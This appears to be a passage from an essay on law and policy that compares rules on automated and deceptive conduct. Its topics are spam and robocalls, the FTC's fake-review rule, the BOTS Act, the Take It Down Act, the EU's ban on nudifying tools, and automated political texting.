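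In a 2009 study, the criminologist Alex Kigerl examined about two million spam messages and found that the CAN-SPAM Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam. A technical measure had a more visible effect. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian company that hosted the control servers of several spam networks, and the world's spam fell by more than half within about a day, though it later recovered. The security company Kaspersky counted about 47 percent of e-mail as spam in 2024, down from more than 80 percent around 2010, and filters hide most of it from users.

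Both laws are weak against senders nobody can find. If an illegal call earns five cents on average, a $500 penalty on one call in 10,000 wipes out the gain. A domestic company with a name and a bank account faces a much higher risk than that and usually complies, but a fraudster overseas may face almost none. The evidence is little help in deciding whether it is better to regulate automation or deception, because the worst offenders ignored both laws.

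### Fake reviews and ticket limits

The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 21, 2024, targets deception. It bars businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what they experienced. A business that buys such a review breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that the review was false. The FTC cited AI as a reason for acting because it makes fake reviews cheaper to produce, but proving a violation doesn't require showing that AI wrote the review.

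A hotel that has a model write reviews from fifty invented guests breaks the FTC's rule on fake reviews, as it would if it paid a student to write them. A real guest who asks a chatbot to turn rough notes into a paragraph does not break that rule, but Yelp would remove the review under its own ban on AI drafting. Yelp's rule is easier to explain to users, but the FTC's better addresses whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel, which is what readers want to know.

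The rule treats bots in the same way. Businesses may not buy fake signs of influence on social media, such as followers or views, for commercial gain if they knew or should have known that they were fake. The rule's list of sources for these fake signs includes bots, hijacked accounts and accounts in the names of invented people.

In 2024 the FTC also acted against a tool, accusing Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a feature that produced detailed reviews from very little input. The company agreed to stop offering review writing. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, saying that a service's potential for misuse did not make it unlawful. Customers could have used the feature for honest reviews as well as false ones, but it invented details that an honest customer would have had to correct.

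Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, known as the BOTS Act, in response to software that bought up concert tickets within seconds. Despite its name, the Act doesn't require a bot for an offence. It prohibits circumventing a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It applies to public events at venues for more than 200 people. Reselling tickets obtained in this way is also illegal if the reseller took part in the evasion, or knew or should have known about it.

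This wording matters in a case the FTC brought in August 2025 against Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. The agency alleged that the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per buyer. The company has maintained that it used no bots. That could be a complete defence if the offence were automated purchasing, even though fans would have lost the same 273 seats. The law instead requires the FTC to prove that the broker got round the seller's controls.

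The law has rarely been enforced, and the first cases came only in January 2021. It may also need to be applied carefully as people start using AI agents to shop. An agent that buys two tickets for its owner stays within the purchase limit, but if it solves a puzzle meant to keep programs out, a prosecutor could argue that it has circumvented a control. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the puzzle was there to enforce a purchase limit and whether the agent helped anyone exceed it.

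### Real and fabricated intimate images

The Take It Down Act, which became US law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people against their will. It covers both real images and what it calls digital forgeries. The elements differ slightly, as they do for adults here:

| | Real image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or consent | The publisher knew or should have known that the person reasonably expected privacy when someone made or obtained the image | The person did not consent to publication |
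| Earlier exposure | The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting | The same |
| Public interest | The image is not a matter of public concern | The same |
| Harm | The publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it | The same |
| Maximum prison term for publishing | Two years | Two years |
| Maximum prison term for threatening to publish | Two years | 18 months |

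The first row differs with good reason, because a court can't sensibly ask whether someone expected privacy in a scene that never happened, as it can when a partner took a photograph in a bedroom. The legal test for forgeries is therefore whether the person depicted consented to publication. The Oversight Board used similar reasoning when it treated AI-generated sexual impersonation as non-consensual by default.

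The law treats forged images nearly the same however they are made. It covers images made with AI, other software or "any other computer-generated or technological means", which includes ordinary photo editing. But the image must be indistinguishable from an authentic one to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. A publisher could argue that a large "AI-generated" label takes a picture outside the definition, which would be a poor result because a label does little for the victim.

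Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Using one procedure for real and fake images helps victims, because they don't have to prove whether a picture is real before it comes down. But the short deadline risks hasty removals, as California's early bot bill did.

### Why the European Union banned tools

The European Union also regulates the systems that make the images. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 27, 2026, prohibits certain AI systems for making non-consensual intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. According to Reed Smith, the prohibitions apply from December 2. A 2024 directive also requires every member state to make publishing such deepfakes a criminal offence by June 2027.

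Punishing people who publish intimate images leaves much of the harm untouched. Once a picture has spread through a school, nobody can retrieve every copy, and the person who made it may be fourteen. The tools are fewer and easier to find than their users. In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 websites that undress people in photographs. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Closing one of them could prevent more abuse than prosecuting hundreds of users, and the public would lose little because such programs have hardly any innocent use.

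General-purpose image generators are harder to regulate than tools made for abuse. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot on X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Because Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, a law that covers only dedicated "nudifying" apps would miss it. Extending the law to every system capable of making such images would catch nearly any powerful image generator, including ones that artists and medical illustrators use. The sensible middle course is to judge whether a provider took reasonable precautions, although it would be less certain how regulators would apply that standard.

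A ban also can't recall models that people have already downloaded, and a determined user can modify a harmless one. These limits matter less than they would for a rule on AI-written text. Many people who use these sites have no technical skill, so making the tools harder to find will stop some of them. The ban also takes nothing valuable from people who obey it, as long as it covers only abusive systems.

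A ban of this kind still treats AI differently from older tools. Someone with patience and ordinary editing software can cause the same harm, and no one proposes banning that software. But editing software has many other uses, and making a fake with it takes skill and time, whereas a nudifying app makes one from a holiday photograph in seconds.

### When a rule about automation has been defensible

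The artificial-voice rule has lasted for 35 years because recorded calls were easy to define, few people wanted one they hadn't agreed to, and the phone interrupted recipients before they could decide whether to listen.

The dialler rule lacked the first of these advantages. Congress defined one mechanism, callers switched to another, and a broader definition would have covered everybody's phone. Nudifying apps meet the first two conditions better than the third, because their victims are not an audience. But the victims can't avoid the harm by looking away, which makes the case for protecting them even stronger.

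| Automated act | Easy to define? | Seldom benign without consent? | Captive recipients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a recorded or AI voice to a stranger's phone | Mostly, apart from mixed calls | Yes | Yes |
| Dialling from a stored list | No, since every phone can do it | No | Yes, if the phone rings |
| Undressing people in photographs with a dedicated app | Yes | Yes | The person shown cannot avoid it |
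| Publishing an AI-written web page | No | No | No |
| Submitting an AI-written report or manuscript | No | No | Often |

AI-written web pages meet none of these criteria. They can't be clearly separated from pages that a model only polished, many of which must be ordinary work by people who wanted help with their prose. A reader who dislikes a page can also leave it in seconds.

The question is harder for submissions because some readers, such as curl's security team and arXiv's moderators, have to read what they are sent. But that alone doesn't justify a rule against automation, as curl's many useful AI-assisted reports showed. A consent rule modelled on the TCPA would also do little for people who have publicly invited submissions, because they need to control how many arrive.

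Private messages come closest to meeting the conditions. A program can now text 100,000 voters, write to each of them differently and answer their replies, and the texts interrupt people just as calls do. The TCPA's mobile-phone rule probably does not cover this, because *Trim* held that a text has no voice, and under *Duguid* a program that works from a list of voters is not a dialler. Congress could require consent before a program starts such a conversation, whether it uses a language model or fixed scripts. The rule would apply only to automated sending, so a volunteer could still send a message that a chatbot had polished.

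Such a rule would still have to address the volunteer who presses a button 10,000 times. It could count a message as automated unless a person had chosen or reviewed its content, but campaigns would then argue about how long a review must take. A limit on unsolicited texts per sender would avoid that argument, though a campaign could split its list among a hundred volunteers.
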